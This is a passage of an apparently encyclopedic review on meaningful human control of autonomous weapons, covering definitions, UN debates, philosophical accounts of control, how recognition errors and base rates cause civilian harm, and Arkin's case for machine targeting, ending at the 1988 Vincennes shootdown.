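# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: civilian risk, human dignity, the laws of war and legal liability

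## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries have used simple ones for decades, mostly mines and anti-missile guns. In the 2010s engineers came closer to building weapons that could search for targets over wide areas and among civilians. Since 2013 states have argued at the United Nations over whether to prohibit such weapons, restrict them or leave them to existing law. Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", the standard that humans must understand, direct and answer for a weapon's use of force, but nobody has settled exactly what that standard requires.

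### How an autonomous weapon works

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do, not by how sophisticated they are. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it first published in October 2025. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, which is a general pattern of sensor readings, and strikes if they match.

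Suppose an army sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target to dive into, over a road for two hours to strike armoured vehicles. The officer who launches it sets the stretch of road, the time limit and the target profile, such as a hull of a certain length with a hot engine at one end, but not which vehicle it will hit, when it will strike or who will be standing nearby. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons are distinctive because their users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike.

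None of these steps needs artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition because a soldier activates it by laying and arming it, its target profile is a weight on a pressure plate, and the explosion is the strike. A ship's defence gun also meets the definition when it is set to detect approaching missiles and fire at them by itself.

Some writers draw the boundary more narrowly. Christof Heyns, a law professor and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, separated "autonomous" from "automatic" systems in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He said automatic systems work in structured and predictable surroundings, while autonomous ones can work in open and changing ones. On that basis, he wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, though he listed ship guns and an Israeli munition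 that seeks out radar emitters as systems with some degree of it. British military doctrine was narrower still, reserving "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's higher intent, a definition that would have postponed the whole subject indefinitely.

The broad definition is more convincing, because the officer who launches the weapon is ignorant in the same way whether a pressure plate or a neural network triggers the strike. Heyns noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, had adopted it. But it covers both a warship's anti-missile gun and a munition searching for targets over a town, so lawmakers cannot use the definition alone to decide which weapons to forbid.

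Two related technologies fall outside this definition. A remotely piloted drone may fly itself for hours, but a person picks the target and fires. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate by itself or follow a target that a person has already picked. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to a human, who decides whether to attack. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons. The table applies the scale to the munition over the road.

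| Who does what | On the road | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| A human selects the target and attacks | An operator watches the video, picks a vehicle and steers the munition into it | Remotely piloted weapon |
| A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Software marks four vehicles and the operator chooses one | Decision-support system |
| A program selects a target and a human must approve | Software picks one vehicle and the munition waits for a yes | Human approval still required, so not autonomous |
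| A program selects and attacks, and a human can override | The munition dives unless the operator aborts | Autonomous weapon under supervision |
| A program selects and attacks with no further human part | Nobody watches during the two hours | Autonomous weapon without supervision |

The distinction between approving a strike and failing to stop one is clear in principle but much less clear in practice. Heyns pointed out that a supervisor's power to override may be of little use when the machine works in nanoseconds and the supervisor cannot see the basis for its calculations. The supervisor is then effectively out of the loop. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can likewise reduce human approval to a formality. A decision-support system can then produce attacks that differ little from autonomous ones, even though it falls outside the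 definition of an autonomous weapon.

Militaries currently use autonomous weapons fairly cautiously. According to the ICRC, they typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, which are military objectives by nature (objects that are military in themselves). They mostly use them where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. But the ICRC also sees militaries investing in swarms, AI for targeting and offensive loitering munitions against a wider range of targets. The two-hour mission only partly fits current cautious practice, because an armoured fighting vehicle is a military objective by nature but anyone can use the road.

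### Where the demand came from

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in November 2012 the organisation and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released *Losing Humanity*, which argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. The same month, the US Department of Defense issued a directive with a looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgement". In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

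The phrase "meaningful human control" came to prominence through a small British NGO called Article 36, named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) replied to the British government. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". A Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 saw that both statements could be true, because someone always sets some parameters of a mission. "Human control" alone therefore excluded nothing, so Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to set a limit.

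The NGO proposed three requirements. First, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a system proposed an object as a target, and the likely effects of the strike. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences. The NGO applied these requirements to "individual attacks", arguing that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need separate consideration.

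Article 36 addressed ship guns, an awkward case for this position. It wrote that the argument for their lawfulness depends on the operator both understanding what the sensor reacts to and controlling where and for how long it runs. Control is therefore a matter of degree. An officer who knows exactly what a munition's heat sensor responds to, and who sends the munition over an empty desert track for five minutes, has much more control than one who sends it over a main road for two hours.

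Heyns's report, dated the same month, called for national moratoria and a high-level panel. States first discussed such weapons in an international forum when he presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. That November, according to Human Rights Watch, 117 states agreed to discuss the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons.

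Governments that disliked talk of a ban were often comfortable discussing human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini plausibly attribute this to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself, which is easy to grasp, vague enough for opponents to share, and lets diplomats avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also call it "little more than an empty box". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had warned in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that one speaker might mean control over a weapon system, another control over its selecting and attacking functions, and a third control over each attack. A reliable self-destruct timer, for example, gives the army some control over a munition as a system but does not ensure that anyone has judged a particular strike at a particular place and time. The expert group has since moved to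 the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command*.

### What makes control meaningful

Most attempts to fill the box start from one of two accounts, one written for diplomats and the other by philosophers.

The diplomats' version came from Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, begin with two premises that they expect most people to grant. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable. And a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they arrive at four conditions:

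- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A human acts in time, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Designers, commanders and courts have to secure these conditions before, during and after the fighting, but the account focuses on the attack itself. The laws of war place the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that a human must exercise legal judgment over each attack, at the tactical level. In their view, a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

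It is less clear what counts as one attack. If the operator launches three of the munitions and they destroy three vehicles, ten kilometres and an hour apart, the army could be said to have made one attack or three. Roff and Moyes concede that the law gives no practical boundary, and they fear that autonomy will broaden the term until a single human judgment covers an afternoon's strikes over a whole district. Their third condition also has a weakness. It allows timely intervention by "another system, process, or human", so one machine could serve as the check on another. That is hard to reconcile with the concern that motivated their account, unless a person has understood the second machine and answers for it too.

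They do insist that the conditions are cumulative, and a recent attempt to quantify control shows why this matters. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score weapons from 0 to 1 on how well their users can understand them, predict them, override them, intervene in time and audit them afterwards. The total is a weighted sum, with illustrative weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. A weapon that scores 1 on everything except override, where it scores 0.60, has a total of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. This is just over the 0.875 required in one of the model's main settings, even though the required override score is about 0.93. Because high scores on other dimensions can offset a poor override score in this way, Nayak and colleagues require a check on each dimension as well as on the total.

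The philosophical version of meaningful human control borrows from the debate on free will. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) build on "guidance control", roughly the idea that people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They derive two conditions from this idea. Tracking requires the combined system of humans and machine to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates it. Tracing requires that what the system does lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system and has a proper moral understanding of it.

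On the road, the munition can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the crew of an armoured vehicle climb out with their hands up. Their surrender is a decisive reason not to strike, but a munition that identifies targets by hull length and engine heat cannot detect it. The system therefore fails the tracking condition if nobody is watching, but may pass if an alert operator can see the crew and abort the strike, because the humans are part of the system. The tracing condition could fail even on a day when every strike hits a tank, if the officer who launched the munition did not know that its sensor confuses tanks with tracked ambulances, and the engineers who did know were unaware that anyone would use it near a field hospital.

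This account requires less human presence than Roff and Moyes do, but more understanding. Tracking does not require anyone to act at the moment of the strike, so a machine that responded well enough to the relevant reasons could satisfy it. The account is also incomplete. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of medical software that applies it, observes that someone still has to establish whose moral reasons count, and which. In a hospital the doctor and the patient at least want roughly the same thing, but in war the commander has reasons to destroy the vehicle and the people inside it have reasons to live. A munition that tracked only the commander's reasons would not be acceptable, however reliably it followed orders. The laws of war settle part of this question, but people disagree about whether they settle all of it.

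Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar of military targeting, objects to treating human control as a matter between one person and one weapon. In a 2018 post for the ICRC she criticises the debate's "narrow focus", and in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) she writes that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". As Nayak and colleagues summarise her view, control is spread across the whole targeting cycle rather than concentrated in the person who fires. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud cannot see the target and relies on the analysts, planners and lawyers who chose and checked it hours earlier. Control is similarly spread in the road example, where intelligence staff judged who travels on the road, planners chose the munition, and engineers wrote the target profile long before the launch. The Modern War Institute at West Point makes a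 similar point using a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the designers and the campaign planner who allowed the weapon into the area.

This is surely right as a description of how armed forces work, and it matters for deciding whom to blame. It is a weaker reason to be content with control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that such control can be enough when commanders know the target beforehand, as with a bridge or a bunker, but not when a weapon looks for targets of opportunity. The planners' information about the road starts to go out of date at launch, and by the ninetieth minute a column of refugees may have turned onto the road.

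Hepworth and colleagues think that "control" implies micromanagement. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which officers state their intent and limits and leave the execution to machines, much as they do with trusted subordinates. The analogy is strained because a subordinate, unlike a machine, can grasp the purpose of an order, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial. Their own table of the principles of military command marks several as only partly applicable to machines.

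### Four concerns and two questions

People want meaningful human control for different reasons. One is the risk to civilians. An autonomous weapon may hit people its user never meant to hit, because its target profile matches the wrong thing or because the scene changes after activation. Another reason is human dignity and human rights. Many hold that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a life, and that it therefore wrongs even an enemy soldier by taking it. Users may also be unable to follow the laws of war (formally, international humanitarian law), which limit how armed conflict is fought. And when such a weapon does wrongful harm, there may be no person whom a court could fairly hold responsible, which writers on the subject call a responsibility gap.

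Three legal duties come up repeatedly in debates about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives and fighters, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

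Heyns separated two questions that these concerns mix: whether machines can properly decide when to use force, and whether they should decide this at all. Evidence can help answer the first. Supporters of the weapons compare machines with the soldiers who would otherwise decide, whose conduct is, in Heyns's words, "not always a very high standard". Soldiers shoot out of fear and revenge, while a robot can take the risk of waiting until someone fires at it. Heyns expected machines to meet the legal standard in some settings and fail it in others. He also reported the argument that if machines came to comply with the law better than people, states might have a duty to use them.

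Testing cannot settle the other question, which is whether it is wrong in principle for a machine to determine that a person dies. If it is, Heyns wrote, no level of technical competence can justify the practice. Concerns about dignity fall almost wholly under this question, while civilian risk is almost wholly a matter of competence. The laws of war and legal liability involve both questions. Better sensors might help a user respect the rule of distinction, but the ICRC holds that the law places its duties on humans, who cannot hand the legal judgment to a machine, however accurate. States might close a responsibility gap by assigning responsibility in advance, one of the remedies Heyns considered, or it might turn out that nobody can fairly bear responsibility for what such a weapon does.

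What a rule on human control should require depends on the objection to autonomous weapons. If the concern is that the machines make too many mistakes, lawmakers can relax the rule as they improve, and can do so sooner for ships at sea than for roads. But if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill, a munition over a road needs a human decision behind each death, even once it makes fewer mistakes than any soldier.

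## How an autonomous strike comes to hit civilians

An autonomous weapon can hit civilians without anyone intending it. Errors can enter at every stage, from the weapon's programming to the explosion, and engineers can measure some of them.

### From launch to impact

Some mistakes originate in the munition's target profile, which is set before launch. A profile that describes a hull of a certain length with a hot engine at one end may also fit a bus or a tracked excavator. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller of the University of Copenhagen, uses a parked civilian truck to show how much a profile would have to cover. The truck carries building supplies and stands in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, a soldier or a machine must recognise it as a vehicle, then as a truck and not a tank, then as civilian and not military, and finally as loaded with building supplies and not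 ammunition. Hull length and engine heat may be enough to tell the truck from a tank, but not to identify its load.

The sensor can also introduce errors. Heat is an unreliable clue because a thermal image depends on the engine's recent use, how well each material holds heat and earlier weather (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*). A tank that has stood all night can look colder than a van that has just parked. Radar works in darkness and bad weather, but a vehicle's radar image changes with the height from which it is viewed.

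The enemy will also try to fool the weapon. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A decoy heater beside a farmhouse would put the farmer at risk. Camouflage can also endanger civilians. If tanks under netting no longer match the weapon's target profile, the army using it may loosen the profile, and more civilian vehicles will then match.

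Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines that an enemy has secretly altered the data feed in a soldier's tank to show civilians in front of a target building. Real civilians happen to be there, so the soldier is right about their presence only by luck. An enemy could also erase real civilians from the feed. The soldier might notice this by looking out of the hatch, but a munition with a single sensor has no other source to check its data against.

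Devitt observes that people's control over a projectile weakens as the time between their decision and its effect grows, and gives the example of a child who walks into a building after launch. Unlike an ordinary shell, an autonomous weapon could abort the strike, but only if its designers had fitted a sensor that can detect a child and programmed the weapon to respond. The munition over the road has neither the sensor nor the programming, and its two-hour search gives a child far more time to appear than a shell's flight does.

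An autonomous weapon can choose a correct target and still hit civilians. According to Staples (2026) in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, a Russian drone with no link to an operator missed the propane tanks it had selected in July 2026, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. The risk also depends on the warhead, since cluster munitions make an autonomous weapon more dangerous than munitions with a smaller blast radius do, as Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

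### Recognition under changed conditions

Engineers know more about recognition errors than about other kinds because they can test for them on stored images. They usually split one collection of data at random, train the program on one part and test it on the other, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes. Because the test images come from the same places, sensors and days as the training images, a good score is only weak evidence that the program will work on a road that isn't in the collection.

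Vehicle recognition can become much less accurate in scenes that differ from the training images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in two simple scenes. It identified the right model in 96.8% of fresh images from those scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from three new, more cluttered ones. Shaya then trained another network on the same images with the vehicle blanked out. It still identified the missing vehicle 75.6% of the time in the familiar scenes, and 6.9% of the time in the new ones. Much of what the first network had learned was therefore the background. When Shaya hid the background instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%.

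In a separate experiment, accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45.

In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of 30 models at a steep angle, but on images of the other ten only from a much shallower one. At the steep angle, it recognised those ten 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 models it knew there. The gap in the training images thus led to confident misidentification with no warning. If a weapon's developers have collected images of tanks from every angle but of local farm vehicles from only a few, the weapon could mistake a farm vehicle for a tank. Shaya proposes passing an image to a human analyst whenever its angle differs greatly from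 those in the training images. An unsupervised munition has no analyst to consult, so its designers would have to make it hold fire in such cases.

These percentages show that a network can pass its test by learning the wrong thing, and that the score does not reveal this. They are not rates of civilian death, because mistaking one van for another would not kill anyone, choosing among 40 models is harder than telling tanks from cars, and an army would train on more than two scenes.

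Tests on military vehicles gave similar results. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector both finds and correctly identifies vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8 on camouflaged ones, even though most of the vehicles were close up and plainly visible. Adding images with computer-generated camouflage to the training set raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones.

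Eker and colleagues had similar results with infrared images taken from drones, where the detector only had to find vehicles of any kind. It scored 50.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and 25.6 on another, filmed from much lower down. They then converted ordinary colour photographs from the new datasets into artificial infrared images and added these to the training data, which raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. Developers can therefore recover part of the loss when they know where the weapon will go and have pictures of the place. An army can meet those conditions more easily for a border it has watched for years than for a road it will reach next week.

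For civilians, the most important measure of a detector is the share of its detections that are false. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), that share rose from 3% to 76% when the researchers tested detectors on a dataset from outside their training. The targets were drones, so the figures do not apply directly to vehicles on the road, but they show that a detector with few false detections on familiar data can produce mostly false ones on unfamiliar data.

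The weapon's own confidence scores may not reveal the problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that common methods of estimating a radar detector's performance from its own outputs tend to overestimate it once conditions change, and proposes a correction that does better. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a report on data problems in military systems for UNIDIR, calls the ways autonomous weapons fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Failures do seem inevitable, but "unforeseeable" goes too far for those that researchers can now produce on demand by changing the background or the angle.

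### The same accuracy on two roads

Even if a weapon recognised vehicles equally well everywhere, the danger to civilians would still depend on where the army used it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are military. The system flags 95% of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones, and the army has sent enough munitions to strike everything flagged. The munitions hit 19 military vehicles (95% of 20) and about 10 civilian ones (1% of 980), so about a third of the strikes hit civilian vehicles.

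If the same munitions fly over a road where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, they hit 475 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 1% of the strikes are wrong. The weapon is the same, but the base rate, the share of military vehicles among all those in view, has changed.

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are wrong | Vehicles classified correctly |
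|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | about 10 | 84% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 19 | about 10 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% | 98.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% | 97.0% |

A manufacturer might advertise a figure like the one in the last column, but it is highest on the road where strikes go wrong most often. When nearly all the traffic is civilian, a system scores high mostly by not striking civilian vehicles. A system that never struck anything would score 98% on the road with 20 military vehicles.

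The general formula appears in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies it to people whom surveillance programs flag as suspects. Let π be the base rate, *s* the share of real targets that the system recognises and *q* the share of innocent ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a real target is then

*s*π / (*s*π + *q*(1 − π)).

On the first road this is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0098), or about 66%. To reduce wrong strikes to 1% of all strikes there, engineers would have to cut *q* fiftyfold, from 1% to about 0.02%. They could require a closer match before the munition strikes, but then it would also miss more real targets.

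In Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system had to pick out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board finding that the first 30 days of combat saw nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system had wrongly flagged 1% of those flights, to take an illustrative rate, it would have raised 410 false alarms for nine real attacks. This shows why a system designed for heavy missile attack became dangerous to friendly aircraft when they far outnumbered missiles.

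A low base rate and changed conditions also worsen each other's effects. If unfamiliar scenery raised the false-flag rate on the first road from 1% to 3%, the munitions would hit about 29 civilian vehicles along with the 19 military ones, and 61% of the strikes would be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a change in the mix of objects "label shift" and a change in their appearance "covariate shift". A weapon that moves from a test range to a town will usually encounter both shifts.

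A commander can therefore learn very little about civilian risk from an accuracy figure without a setting. They also need to know how often the system flags the kinds of civilian objects found there as targets, and how many of those objects there will be. The risk is lower at sea, and CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* reasonably judges that autonomous weapons could probably be lawful against military vehicles or undersea, where no civilians are present. If nearly all the objects a system encounters are military, even a mediocre system will hardly ever hit a civilian one.

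People control the base rate when they decide where a weapon may search. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but depended on a map drawn by humans. Drawing that map may protect civilians more than any software improvement, provided that whoever draws it knows who else is in the marked area. A human supervisor could also catch some of the ten wrong strikes, though automation bias makes it unsafe to count on the supervisor to catch them all.

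### One fault in every copy

A weapon that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles as targets in testing might make scattered mistakes, with a 1% chance of flagging any given vehicle, or it might flag every vehicle of one model that makes up 1% of the test set. In the second case, the error rate could be 20% or more on a road where farmers favour that model.

Copies of a weapon share faults of this kind because they run the same software, so a single fault can lead to many wrong strikes. Suppose 100 munitions each meet a school bus. If each munition had a separate 1% chance of mistaking the bus for a target, there would be about one wrong strike on average, and more than five would be very unlikely. If instead there is a 1% chance that the shared software mistakes this type of bus for a target, the average is still one, but there will probably be no wrong strikes, and there is a 1% chance that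 all 100 munitions attack.

Shared faults also defeat the safeguard of requiring two munitions to classify an object as a target before either strikes. If each were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. If they ran the same software and viewed the same bus from the same side, both would be wrong 1% of the time. Buying from two suppliers may help less than it seems if both train on the same data. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points, and the reliance on scenery appeared every time. A different network, which its makers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on scenery even more.

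The more missions an army runs, the more harm a fault can do before anyone stops it. If a fault causes one wrong strike in every 50 missions and the army needs three days to notice it and ground the weapon, an army running five missions a day will probably make no wrong strikes in that time, while one running 1,000 a day will make about 60. Blanchard and colleagues add that a malfunction can set off a chain reaction of unintended attacks. The ICRC warns that interactions between weapons in a swarm may produce behaviour that users can predict only as a range of probabilities.

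Soldiers share faults too. Trabucco and Heller cite research showing that soldiers in combat tend to assume an unknown vehicle is an enemy one. But soldiers at different posts are not all equally tired or frightened, and one of them may object. On the other hand, engineers can correct every copy of the software with one update, while an army has to retrain its soldiers unit by unit. But somebody must first notice the fault, and a munition that dives into its target destroys much of the evidence of what its sensor recorded. This is a reason for a rule on human control to limit how many strikes weapons with the same software may carry out before a person checks the results.

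### Arkin's case for the machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, compares autonomous weapons with soldiers, rather than with a weapon that makes no mistakes, as this section has done so far. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he assumes that people will go on fighting wars and asks how to make those wars less deadly for civilians. In a later magazine debate, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

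Trabucco and Heller set out Arkin's six reasons for thinking machines could do better than humans. The first two are common arguments. A machine can risk being destroyed while it holds fire and gathers information, and it does not act out of fear, hatred, hunger or exhaustion. Third, its sensors will eventually see far better than human eyes. Fourth, it is free of "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency to ignore information that does not fit expectations. Fifth, it can combine information from more sources, and do so faster. Sixth, when deployed alongside human troops, it can record and report their crimes without loyalty to anyone. Arkin concludes that if these advantages did reduce civilian deaths, using such weapons would be morally required.

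Much of the support for his argument comes from the mistakes human soldiers make. Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, a figure that presumably covers strikes by international forces and not insurgent bombings. They cite research attributing 80 to 85% of accidents such as friendly fire to errors of human cognition. Soldiers perform worse when they are stressed, short of sleep, exposed to noise or heat, or doing two things at once, as a tank gunner must. In one set of experiments, people who had a gun to use were more likely to think that objects in other people's hands were guns.

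Their most striking figure is that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. This shows that American crews made serious mistakes, but the percentage is so high partly because the Iraqi army destroyed only eight. Base rates affect error figures for humans as well as for machines.

Some of Arkin's reasons are stronger than others. His point about fear is convincing for a robot that can wait, but less so for a munition that has limited battery life and destroys itself in the attack anyway. A machine without anger would not kill for revenge, but it could still misread a heat signature. His claim about expectations now looks the weakest. Shaya's network classified unfamiliar vehicles as models it had been trained to recognize at that angle, which closely resembles scenario fulfillment without the stress.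 Better sensors and faster processing do not require autonomy, since a human with a good decision-support system can have both.

Arkin's proposal is also narrower than his critics and admirers often suggest. He would confine the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of the Korean demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states. In *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he warned that hasty deployment could lead to "dystopian futures". The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous targeting is wrong on other grounds, but accepts in *Robots and respect* that the case for it in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

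Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has systematically compared machines with soldiers, and they propose a way to do it. For each legal principle, researchers would list the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which one does better. Besides the truck, they suggest testing a scene in which women cut grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. Both soldiers and machines could mistake the sickles for rifles.

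A fair test of Arkin's claim would have soldiers and machines judge the same scenes, with a realistic share of civilians and with opponents trying to deceive them. Researchers would have to count wrong strikes, missed targets and decisions to hold fire. They would also need a third group, soldiers equipped with the machine's sensors and software, because otherwise a good result for the machine might only reflect its better sensors.

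Tests of autonomous weapons should measure outcomes as well as compliance with rules, a lesson that CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, draws from early self-driving cars. One study found that these cars were five times more likely to crash than ordinary cars, yet never at fault, because they followed the rules of the road without allowing for bad human drivers. CNA suggests first using lethal autonomous weapons in less demanding missions where civilian casualties are less likely.

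Field evidence is scarce, and the available evidence does not support the view that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. In December 2017 the US military began using Project Maven, a set of programs that detect objects in drone footage, in its Somalia operations. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased after the military began using AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. This does not refute Arkin, because Maven is a decision-support system and humans ordered the strikes. The number of strikes Maven contributed to is also still classified, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from other changes in the campaign. But anyone who claims that AI has already made targeting safer for civilians should provide figures to support the claim.

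### More strikes and more users

Civilian harm in a war depends on both the number of strikes and the harm each one does. A weapon that halves the harm per strike still increases the total if its owner strikes three times as often. Arkin's argument, even if correct, covers only the harm per strike.

Autonomous weapons could plausibly lead to more strikes. Governments hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers may die, and these weapons reduce that risk without reducing the risk to civilians in the target area. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) disputes the common assumption that remote warfare saves lives, and argues that removing people from the battlefield causes fundamental problems of its own. The lower risk to soldiers might also persuade a government to protect a threatened population that it would otherwise abandon.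 Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and autonomous weapons are too new for there to be a record of wars that states started because of them. The argument that they will lead to more strikes is credible enough to count against them, but it does not justify a confident forecast.

If force is cheaper to use, weapons may also stay overhead longer. Blanchard and colleagues cite studies of remotely piloted drones in Afghanistan and Pakistan that describe children who stopped going to school and more miscarriages among women under the stress of constant threat. Munitions that circle a town for hours could cause the same harm even if they never fire.

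The spread of the technology to armed groups is less speculative, because its parts are cheap. Staples reports that Ukrainian investigators found the drone in the July 2026 strike carried a minicomputer of a kind sold to hobbyists for a few hundred dollars. Devitt wrote in 2021 that militant groups were already using increasingly autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 report by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, had warned that developing the weapons gives others an incentive to acquire them, including groups that answer to no legal framework on the use of force.

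Recognition software is easier to pass on than a missile, since anyone who has a copy can make more almost for free. A group with a stolen or home-made targeting program may not care whether a third of its strikes hit the wrong vehicles. It may also want to hit civilians, and better recognition would then make the weapon more dangerous to them. A rule on human control will not directly restrain such a group. States that adopt one would still need to control transfers of the software, store it securely, and consider who else is likely to obtain a new targeting system before they build it.

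## Civilian harm in recorded use, and what human supervisors caught

Engineers can measure recognition errors on stored images, but only wartime use shows what happens when people act on a machine's output. The record spans almost forty years but includes only a handful of well-documented cases. In most of those cases, a person had the power to stop the strike.

### Air defence in 1988 and 2003

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers with a mode that can fire without a human order, but the crew was not using that mode. Aegis tracked the airliner, the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain authorised two missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off.

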